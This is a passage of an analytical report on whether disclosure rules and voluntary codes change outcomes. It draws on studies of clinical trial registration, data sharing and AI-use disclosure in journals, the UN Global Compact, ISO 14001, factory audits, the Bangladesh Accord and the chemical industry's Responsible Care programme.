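The strongest case that a disclosure rule changed research findings comes from heart trials. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main endpoint, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been publicly registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

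Registration could have this effect because it stops researchers from choosing their main endpoint after seeing the results. Suppose a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one endpoint. If a trial measures 20 independent endpoints, the chance that the treatment appears beneficial on at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to make those measures their main endpoints after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

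Kaplan and Irvin also tested rival explanations. Comparing new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos makes benefits harder to find, but about 60% of trials used placebos in both periods. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common. Selective publication is also an unlikely explanation, since researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

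Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care kept improving, so new treatments had less room to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The switch to more demanding endpoints explains little of the decline. Ten of the 17 early successes did use a proxy for health, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, and it is easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a heart attack. But among trials whose main endpoint was death or an event such as a stroke, the successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

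A bigger problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the register opened to the public. Many must have started before anyone could register them, so registration before publication did not always mean registration before the researchers had data. Most major journals began to require registration only after 2000. A US law had created the register and the institute adopted it early, so even if registration caused the fall, journal requirements can't explain all of it.

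Null results can also become more common without a new registration rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covered 35 fertility trials in leading medical journals. The share without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, while trials grew much larger. The first figure comes from only five trials, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows why a before-and-after comparison needs a control group. Kaplan and Irvin had none and do not claim that registration caused the change they found. Registration probably contributed, but 55 trials from one funder are not enough to determine how much.

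Papers on the same heart trials disclosed much more about researchers' financial interests after journals started asking about them. Only 1 of the 30 earlier papers reported a financial relationship between its researchers and industry. Of the later papers, 72% had a disclosure section, and all of those sections reported that at least one author had consulted for industry. But there is no sign that these relationships became less common.

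Registration also lets outsiders check a published paper against the original plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which allows researchers to change their endpoints if they declare the changes. The team found undeclared changes in 58 of the trials. Papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main endpoints and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new endpoints without saying they were new.

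Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20 letters, after an average of 150 days. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all of theirs, and the *New England Journal*'s editors said they used their own judgement about which endpoints to report. Yet that journal had the best record on main endpoints, with 27 of 28 reported correctly, so its refusal to print corrections doesn't prove that its editors were careless about the trials.

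*COMPare* shows that 15 years after the register opened, editors at the most prestigious journals were still publishing papers that didn't match their register entries. It covered only journals that had endorsed CONSORT and didn't look at an earlier period, so it can't show whether reporting would have been worse without the code.

### Promises to share data

Many journals now require authors to say whether they will share their data. Gabelica and colleagues requested the data for 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share it on reasonable request. According to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, only 123 requests (6.9%) produced usable data, and the other authors declined or did not reply. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* reports a somewhat better result from a much smaller test, in which 6 of 38 authors supplied data. Some authors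 may not have replied because their email addresses were out of date, but their data was still unavailable to the people who requested it.

*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials published before the ICMJE's data-sharing policy with 65 published after it and found no improvement in access to data. The researchers obtained data from two trials in each group. Only 11 of the later papers had a detailed data-sharing statement, and only five of those said that the authors intended to share. The researchers followed the instructions in all five but could not reach anyone.

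In more prominent journals, authors wrote the statements but seldom put data on the journal's website. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* after the same policy took effect. Authors declared that they would share data in 334 of the trials, but only two anonymised sets of patient data were publicly available on a journal website, though others may have been available elsewhere.

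Authors are more reliable when they say that their data are already public. *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* found that 59 of 306 cancer papers made this claim, and that it was true for 49. Anyone can check such a claim in a few minutes, including an editor before accepting the paper. However, only one of the 306 papers met the main standards for making data easy to reuse. Authors also tend to choose less convenient ways to share. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) examined 47,593 papers published after the journal began requiring statements on data. The share of papers without a statement fell, but only about 20% of the statements pointed to a repository, the journal's preferred method.

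### Disclosing the use of AI

To find out whether authors disclose their use of AI, researchers first have to estimate how many use it. He and Bu did this by counting adjectives, since some are more common in AI writing than in human writing. Suppose "pivotal" makes up 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in human writing and 5 in every 1,000 in AI writing. If it makes up 2 in 1,000 in a batch of abstracts, the batch fits a mixture of 75% human and 25% AI text. More generally, the expected frequency of an adjective is (1 − α)*H* + α*A*, where *H* and *A* are its frequencies in human and AI writing and α is the AI share. He and Bu chose the α that best fitted all the adjectives together.

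This method works only for groups of papers. It can misclassify formulaic technical prose, or prose by people writing in a second language, as AI text. It also can't distinguish a sentence that AI polished from one that AI wrote from scratch.

Other researchers run each paper through a detector. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, tested abstracts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. The detector flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024, but only 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT came out. If that is its false-positive rate, about 26 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts would be false alarms. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, cites a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher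 required it.

Detectors can also miss AI text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) used a detector on papers in *JAMA Network Open*, and it flagged only 40% of those whose authors had disclosed using a language model. Some of those papers may have contained too little AI text to cross the detector's 10% threshold. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted the answers to a compulsory question about AI at the same journal. In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues did the same for 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, and compared the result with surveys of researchers.

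| Source | Disclosed use | Apparent use | Basis for apparent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 0.43% of papers, early 2025 | About 17% | Adjectives in abstracts |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 5.7% of submissions, 2024 | 28–76% of researchers | Earlier surveys |
| Perlis and colleagues; *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* | 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, 2023–2025 | 11.2% of its published papers, March 2025 | Detector |

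The gap ranges from less than threefold at *JAMA Network Open* to fortyfold in He and Bu's study. None of these comparisons is exact. Surveys usually ask whether researchers use AI at all, and those who do may not have used it on a particular paper. The *JAMA Network Open* figures compare submissions with published papers.

Some undisclosed AI use also breaks no rule. *Large Language Models in Surgery* notes that several major publishers don't require authors to declare AI use for basic corrections to grammar, spelling and punctuation. According to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, AACR requires a detailed description when AI produces new text, but treats revising and translating the authors' own text separately. Detectors and word counts can't tell these uses apart, so nobody knows how many authors are breaking the rules.

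The lowest figure from He and Bu, 76 disclosures among 75,172 papers published since 2023, is probably too low for research as a whole, because most of the papers they could download were open access. For *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) drew a random sample of engineering articles that included subscription journals. Cokyasar found disclosures in 3.7% of the articles from 2025. The rate was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration on AI, compared with 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley and zero at the American Chemical Society.

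This suggests that how a journal asks matters more than whether it has a policy. About two-thirds of the disclosures He and Bu found were in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of all the journals had one. If those journals also published about 70% of the papers, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use where the journal required it. He and Bu also found that AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without policies. This is weaker evidence, because a disclosure rule isn't meant to reduce AI use and they didn't know when each policy began.

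Authors often disclose the uses of AI that matter least. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, an earlier account of the BMJ study, 87% of those who disclosed AI use said it had improved their writing, while 3% mentioned collecting or analysing data. Computer scientists in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) thought it more important to disclose AI's part in designing and analysing research than in writing it up. A journal could therefore have a high disclosure rate and still learn little about whether AI had affected the findings.

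### Checks before publication

Rules seem to work better when an editor checks compliance before accepting a paper. Hair and colleagues contrast their own result with earlier studies of ten *Nature* journals, where reporting improved more than at comparable journals after authors were required to complete a checklist at first revision. They also cite evidence that papers improve when someone checks them against reporting guidelines during peer review. The Center for Open Science's *Announcing a New Resource for Journals and Publishers* cites research in which papers were easier to reproduce if they came from journals with strong data-sharing policies.

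Self-selection could again explain some of this, since journals that check may attract more careful authors. The PLOS ONE experiment randomised only the use of an unchecked form. A better test would add a third group in which an editor returned any paper that didn't match its checklist. Checking also takes time. Even the unchecked form added three days to the median time a paper spent in the editorial office, and Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial.

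An editor also needs something to check the author's statement against. Editors can look up a trial's register entry or open a public data file, but for AI use they have only the text and the output of a detector. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* found that detectors perform poorly on text from newer models and that false accusations fall disproportionately on people writing in a second language. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would punish some authors who had used no AI and others who had used it only in ways the journal allows.

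AACR's experience suggests that a ban on AI use is no easier to enforce than a disclosure rule. It banned peer reviewers from using AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections in reviews then fell from 46 to 34. They describe this as a drop of more than half, but it is about a quarter. Detections later began to rise again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of reviews.

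## Have corporate responsibility codes changed working conditions or pollution?

Corporate responsibility codes are easier to test than publishing codes because instruments can measure a factory's emissions and an inspector can see whether a fire exit is locked. Studies of corporate codes have therefore come closer to measuring outcomes, and they find large differences between codes.

### What the codes require

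The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) reports that companies had to do little else at the time except submit a letter of commitment signed by the chief executive and publish a yearly progress report. The Compact did not check the reports, and it expelled a company only if it went two years without submitting one, or four years under the rules before 2009.

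Georg Kell, the director of the UN Global Compact, said in 2010 that it deliberately kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. John Ruggie, its main designer, hoped that good practices would replace bad ones once companies had to discuss their work in public.

ISO 14001 requires a firm to run an environmental management system, which is a set of policies, plans, records and reviews for controlling its effects on the environment. An outside auditor certifies the system, and the firm can lose its certificate if it stops maintaining the system. But the standard sets no limit on emissions, so a plant can be certified whether it pollutes a little or a lot.

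Supplier codes are the rules that brands write for the factories they buy from. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) cites a 2008 survey in which over 90% of the world's 250 largest companies had a supplier code. Brands check compliance through social audits. According to Human Rights Watch, the social audit industry earns at least $300 million a year by its own estimate.

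At the clothing retailer Gap, for example, auditors visit each factory once a year for a day or two. They inspect the fire exits and ventilation, read the payroll records and interview between 5 and 50 workers. They can record more than 700 kinds of violation, and the factory receives a plan with deadlines for correcting the ones they find. The brand decides what happens if the factory ignores the plan. In surveys that Amengual and Distelhorst cite, only a small minority of buyers used penalties such as ending the business relationship.

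### The problem of self-selection

Most studies of these codes compare organisations that joined with organisations that did not. This comparison can be misleading because organisations choose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed beforehand.

Suppose there are 100 factories. Half have careful managers and emit 60 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and half have careless managers and emit 100 tonnes. A new code requires only an annual report and has no effect on emissions. If 40 of the careful factories and 10 of the careless ones join, members will emit an average of 68 tonnes and non-members 92. The code will seem to have cut emissions by about a quarter, though the difference comes entirely from which factories joined.

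Comparing how each group's emissions changed over time solves the problem in this example. The two groups also averaged 68 and 92 tonnes the year before, so neither has improved. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It fails if the careful managers had already ordered cleaner boilers when they joined, because their emissions would then have fallen with or without the code. Researchers can also match each member with non-members of similar size and industry, but only on characteristics they can observe. The most reliable remedy is to assign factories to the code at random.

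Self-selection can also make a code look worse than it is. If companies with bad records join to repair their reputations, members will pollute more than non-members even if the code helps.

### The Global Compact

Both good and bad records seem to have led companies to join the Compact. Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 listed US firms from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 had joined by the end of 2009. They used the research firm KLD's yes-or-no ratings of nine strengths and eleven concerns, covering the environment and human rights. Firms that later joined already had more strengths and more concerns than other firms.

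The distinction between strengths and concerns is useful because it roughly separates cheap improvements from costly ones. A firm can earn a strength by starting a recycling programme or writing a human rights policy, even if the programme achieves little. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour disputes in the supply chain, which cost much more to fix. Berliner and Prakash cite an earlier study in which KLD's environmental concerns tracked firms' actual pollution, while its environmental strengths did not.

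After joining, members gained about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than non-members did over the same years. When Berliner and Prakash matched each member with five similar firms, these effects shrank by roughly a third to a half. The gain in strengths was too small to distinguish from chance in one model, but concerns rose in every model.

Berliner and Prakash conclude that members shirked, benefiting from the UN's reputation while taking some cheap steps and leaving the expensive problems alone. The evidence for the cheap steps is fairly good. It is harder to believe that joining made the expensive problems worse, because a firm that sees trouble coming has a reason to join, and its concerns would have risen even if it had not joined. To address this, they also estimated the effect using only the part of membership predicted by how many other firms in the same industry had joined.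 By that estimate, joining raised concerns by 3.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much firms typically differ), which is implausibly large for a commitment that involves a letter and an annual report.

Raters might also have scrutinized members more closely. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found extra scrutiny of members' strengths but not of their concerns. With only 42 members, the safest conclusion is that the Compact did not visibly improve the things that are costly to change.

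Some earlier studies of the Compact found more favorable results, though they mostly counted outputs. One found that members were more likely to have a human rights policy, and another that they were more likely to publish sustainability reports in a standard format, but neither corrected for self-selection.

### ISO 14001

The results for ISO 14001 are better, though mixed. *Covenants with weak swords* compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 that the US Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more. The result held after the researchers accounted for each plant's past emissions and past compliance with the law, and for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek certification. In a companion analysis of nearly 3,700 plants, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified plants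 also obeyed the Clean Air Act better than they would have without certification.

Aseem Prakash worked on both a favourable study of ISO 14001 and an unfavourable one of the Compact, so the researchers' attitudes to voluntary codes are unlikely to explain the contrast. Berliner and Prakash attribute it to the outside auditor, which ISO 14001 has and the Compact lacks. That is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways. The ISO 14001 study measured emissions from individual plants, while the Compact study used ratings of whole companies. A government regulator was also already monitoring the plants' emissions, which gave the plants a reason to make the system work.

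An auditor could help reduce emissions without ever looking at an emissions target. ISO 14001 requires the firm to plan, and under Coglianese and Lazer's model, the firm would then carry out any measure that pays for itself, such as wasting less solvent, but no others.

Other studies disagree about whether even this much happens. Berliner and Prakash cite one study that found certification reduced firms' emissions and another that found some evidence of no effect. Certified Mexican plants reported better compliance with the law, but the data were self-reported. In Britain, neither ISO 14001 nor a similar European scheme improved plants' regulatory performance. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (Darnall and Kim, 2012) finds the same split in the literature. It adds that the vast majority of facilities with all or part of an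 environmental management system never have an outsider certify it, so results from certified plants may not apply to them.

### Factory audits

Brands rely on audits to learn which factories are breaking their supplier codes, and the audits are often wrong. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands’ efforts to police their supply chains aren’t working* describes a Cornell University study of 40,458 audits in 13 countries. About 45% of the audits were unreliable, and in China and India more than half relied on false or doubtful information. Unreliable audits made factories look better, showing shorter working weeks and much higher compliance with wage laws than reliable audits did.

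The number of violations an audit reports depends partly on who does the audit and who pays for it. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier was paying. Using the same data in *What shapes the gatekeepers?*, they found that auditors also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before, when they had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

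Better audits might not be enough. In *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020) used data from a global clothing supplier and a home products retailer to study why years of auditing had brought workers so little lasting improvement. Like Wijen, they attribute this to the opacity of the field.

*Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* found that Chinese factories with higher audit scores from their buyer did not have fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security, according to Harvard Business School's summary. Factories that had supplied the buyer for longer or sold it a larger share of their output did not have fewer violations either. Larger, more remote and foreign-owned factories did have fewer.

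This looks like a means–ends gap, since the brands were carrying out their audits but workers were no better off for them. The evidence is correlational, though, so it can't show how the same factories would have treated workers without audits. In *Production Goes Global*, Distelhorst (2018) reached a similar conclusion about the electronics industry. The country a factory was in predicted its compliance better than repeated audits did, and factories in China complied markedly less than those in countries with stronger regulators and civil society.

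Gap's records allow a much better test, because the company changed the consequence of failing an audit and kept most of the rest of its system. Until 2016, a factory that failed got more attention and help from Gap's responsibility staff but was hardly more likely to lose its orders than one that passed. From mid-2016, purchasing managers also told failing factories that they risked losing Gap's business. Factories usually got one more chance, and Gap began dropping many more of those that failed twice in a row.

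Amengual and Distelhorst studied 1,366 factories in 33 countries between 2010 and 2019. They used regression discontinuity to compare factories that narrowly failed an audit with factories that narrowly passed. A computer calculated each score from the violations after the auditor had left, and managers could not lobby to change it. Whether a borderline factory passed was therefore close to chance, which largely removes the problem of self-selection.

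When Gap offered factories only help, failing an audit made almost no difference to a factory's next result. Once failing put a factory's orders at risk, it improved the next result by 0.8 standard deviations and cut the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. Factories that had supplied Gap for longer improved more, but only under the threat of penalties.

The result also held in audits by Better Work, an independent programme run by two international agencies, which suggests that factories had not simply learned to impress Gap's auditors. However, the findings apply only to factories near the pass mark, and social audits are bad at detecting some abuses, such as stopping workers from forming a union. Gap also had new managers in 2016, who might have made other changes that helped. Even so, offering factories help without a threat for six years had almost no effect.

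Gap could enforce its code because it was the factories' customer, whereas an AI company mostly has to enforce its safety framework on itself.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. Many large brands that bought clothes there already monitored their suppliers through their own programmes. A month after the collapse, a group of mostly European brands agreed to a stricter programme.

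According to WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020), 43 companies and 10 labour organisations signed the original Accord. The companies had to make their suppliers admit independent engineers, who would publish their findings, and the suppliers had to repair the hazards by set dates. WSR Network notes that no qualified safety expert had ever been inside many of the factories before.

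Supplier codes place duties on factories. The Accord also placed duties on the brands, and a brand that broke them could face legally binding arbitration. Several American retailers refused to sign because of the risk of arbitration and because unions were taking part. The Global Compact has no inspections, no published findings by outsiders and no arbitration. Most supplier codes have inspections, but the brand usually keeps the results private and decides for itself whether to act on them.

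Anyone can look up an Accord factory online. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group, each factory's page lists the hazards, the repair each one needs, the deadline and the progress so far. A worker or journalist can easily see when a factory is behind on its repairs. International Accord (2026), the organisation that now runs the agreement, counts 248 brands and 2.8 million workers in the programme.

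By 30 June 2026, engineers had found 156,325 hazards in the 1,773 factories then covered and had confirmed that 81% of them were corrected, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *RSC BSA Progress Rate Report* (2026). The council, which took over the inspections in 2020, also publishes a figure of 88%, which by its definition includes repairs that a factory has reported but an engineer has not yet checked. The difference is about 11,000 hazards. Few other codes let readers see how many more repairs members report than inspectors have confirmed.

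The repair figures still measure outputs. A working fire door is much closer to the outcome than a policy on fire doors, but the figures do not measure whether fewer people die or get hurt, and disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza are too rare to show whether the repairs have made a difference.

The record also doesn't show how many repairs the Accord caused, because there is no comparison group. The government amended the labour law two months after the Accord began. American retailers set up their own programme, and the government inspected most of the remaining factories with help from the International Labour Organization. All of them were responding to the same disaster and public anger, so Accord factories might have made some of their repairs anyway.

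The percentage can also rise without any repairs if factories with unrepaired hazards drop out of the count. The International Accord said in its account of its first ten years that engineers had inspected more than 2,400 factories, several hundred more than the current record covers. Some will have closed or lost their customers, and their unrepaired hazards may no longer be counted. Even so, it is hard to believe that factories would have made most of these repairs unprompted, when so many had never let an engineer inside.

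### A randomised trial of safety committees

The American retailers that stayed out of the Accord formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with 29 member companies and between 600 and 700 supplier factories. No unions signed it, but a factory that failed to cooperate lost the business of all 29 companies. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years. It also agreed to an experiment that provides the best causal evidence on any of these codes.

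The experiment concerned safety committees, which have equal numbers of workers and managers. Bangladesh had made them compulsory in 2013 for factories with at least 50 workers, but the government hardly enforced the law. The Alliance planned to enforce it in stages, and Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, randomized which factories went first.

Of 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers, 41 entered the programme straight away and 43 waited until the study was over. Almost all of them already had a committee, at least on paper. In the first group, the Alliance gave four committee members two days of training and approved a detailed plan of what the committee would do. For the next six months it demanded evidence of each step within two or three days, visited the factories, and warned them that repeated failures could lead to suspension. The second group stayed under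 the Alliance's ordinary monitoring.

Boudreau's team spent a full day at each factory before the programme started, after about five months, and after nine or ten months, when the intensive monitoring had ended. They interviewed workers and managers, checked documents and walked the production floor with a safety checklist. People at the factories had reasons to lie, but Boudreau's *Supplement to “Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law”* (2024) explains that lying would distort the comparison only if the programme itself changed how truthful they were.

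| Measure | Effect after about 5 months | Effect after 9–10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 standard deviations | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Observed safety and awareness | +0.16 standard deviations | +0.08, could be chance |
| Workers visiting the factory clinic each day | 15–16% fewer, borderline | Slightly fewer, could be chance |
| Injuries in the official register | 25% more, could be chance | Slightly more, could be chance |
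| Job satisfaction and well-being | −0.14 standard deviations, borderline | +0.07, could be chance |

The committees in the programme became much more active. Five months in, 56% had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. The programme's committees met about twice a quarter instead of 1.3 times, and their minutes were longer and included more about what to do.

The programme improved safety slightly. Participating factories did better on nearly every item of the checklist. For example, their workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with the right guards. Only one of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The programme did not speed up major building repairs, which were often expensive. Boudreau found no sign that factories paid for the improvements by cutting wages or jobs, or that productivity fell.

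A code that is working can look harmful in the injury figures, because committees encourage workers to report accidents and a safer factory may therefore record more of them. Boudreau expected this and relied mainly on the team's own observations. The figures fit that explanation, since recorded minor injuries rose, serious ones fell slightly, and fewer people needed the clinic. But clinic records were available for only 62 factories, and none of the changes in recorded injuries was statistically significant. Nobody died at any of the factories during the study, so it can't show whether the committees prevent deaths.

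The Alliance monitored factories closely but still missed gaps between policy and practice. By the second visit, 36 factories had been through at least part of the programme. Boudreau's team found that in 13 of them, more than a third, the committee had never assessed the factory's risks, although the Alliance had recorded that it had. A couple of factories had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the work without the committee.

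The trial measured what six months of closer enforcement added, not the effect of having a code at all. Both groups of factories had a legal duty to run a committee, and both sold to companies that could suspend them. The trial may have understated the effect of enforcement, because the waiting factories knew that their turn was likely to come, and their safety scores also improved during the study. On the other hand, the brands were probably keener to enforce safety rules in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza than they would be elsewhere.

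Enforcement by a customer also seems to have worked better in factories where managers already talked regularly with workers. Boudreau divided the factories in half by how often managers met with workers about production, a rough sign of how well a factory was run. In the better-managed half, compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations and observed safety by 0.23. In the other half, the gains were 0.08 and 0.06, neither distinguishable from zero, and job satisfaction fell. The difference in compliance between the halves is probably not due to chance, but the difference in safety could be.

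## Has self-regulation made hazardous industries safer?

Clothing brands could push factories to improve because they were the factories' customers. A trade association that writes safety rules has less power over its members, because they pay for it and their executives sit on its board. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best test of whether such rules can work anyway, because researchers have measured its effect on both pollution and accidents and studied what happened when it began to require outside audits.

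### What Responsible Care required

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Each company therefore had a reason to care how the others behaved.

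The US chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's ten guiding principles and six codes together contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but they set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

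The rules on accidents were similar. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), managers had to assess the risks, write an emergency plan, train their employees and inform the surrounding community. The programme did not require any particular safety technology or level of safety.

Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Competition law also limited the penalties that rival companies could agree to impose on one another. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It let chief executives compare their progress at meetings, to embarrass those who fell behind, and offered those companies help.

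Some members didn't follow even the easy rules. Responsible Care required companies to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 member facilities with nine questions about them. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those answered every question, or about one facility in ten overall. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the required information.

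### Pollution

King and Lenox tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US plants report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

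When adding up emissions, King and Lenox gave more weight to more hazardous chemicals, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report under US law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and used the difference between actual and predicted emissions to measure how clean the plant was for its type.

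Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began. They were also larger and better known, and more of their business was in chemicals. Afterwards, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than they had before, but members did not.

This result weakened when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. The estimated effect of membership on improvement was still negative, but it could have been due to chance. This estimate depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so any effect would be hard to detect. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had probably not helped, and were more cautious about whether it had done harm.

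Their measure of plant size was also shaky. They had the number of employees at each plant for 1996 and estimated earlier years partly from each plant's reported change in production from the year before. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that plants report this change inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It accounts for self-selection with instruments, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less left to do to meet the programme's pollution code, so it is more likely to join. But the pressure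 in New Jersey doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. If firms that join for reasons like this have cleaner plants elsewhere, the difference can be attributed to the programme.

Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it, and its pollution relative to its size by 15.1%. Across the plants in the study, pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so a 15.9% increase would cancel more than three years of progress.

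One possible explanation is that joining relieved companies of pressure to improve. King and Lenox write that membership makes good and bad companies look alike. They also describe it as a kind of insurance, because a member that has an accident can claim to have followed accepted practice. This explanation is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it in either study.

The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution. The earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study found that the programme raised air pollution relative to plant size by 7–9% in several analyses, but found no clear effect in others. The unadjusted figures favoured the programme, with these emissions falling by 11.8% a year at member plants and 2.6% a year at other plants. The unfavourable result therefore depends on how well the statistical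 adjustments work.

One of those adjustments assumes that a company doesn't copy cleaner technology from one plant to another. If Dow did that, Louisiana would become cleaner for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. This would make the programme look better than it was, so copying can't explain why members look worse. A more worrying possibility is that members reported their emissions more carefully. Both studies rely on plants' own reports, and King and Lenox acknowledge that careful reporting could make a company look dirty.

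### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers must report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

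Members had more of these accidents than other companies. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of the same research, gives a yearly rate of 1.59 per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. But the companies that joined were larger and dirtier to begin with, so their plants may always have been more dangerous.

To correct for this, they used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the Clean Air Act classes as hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a large share had to install expensive controls whether or not they joined, so the programme's pollution code cost them little extra. The controls burn or absorb gases before they leave the plant, so there is no obvious reason they would prevent falls or tank explosions. The table shows the resulting estimates for members' plants.

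| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without Responsible Care | With Responsible Care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents linked to the programme's codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60, could be chance |

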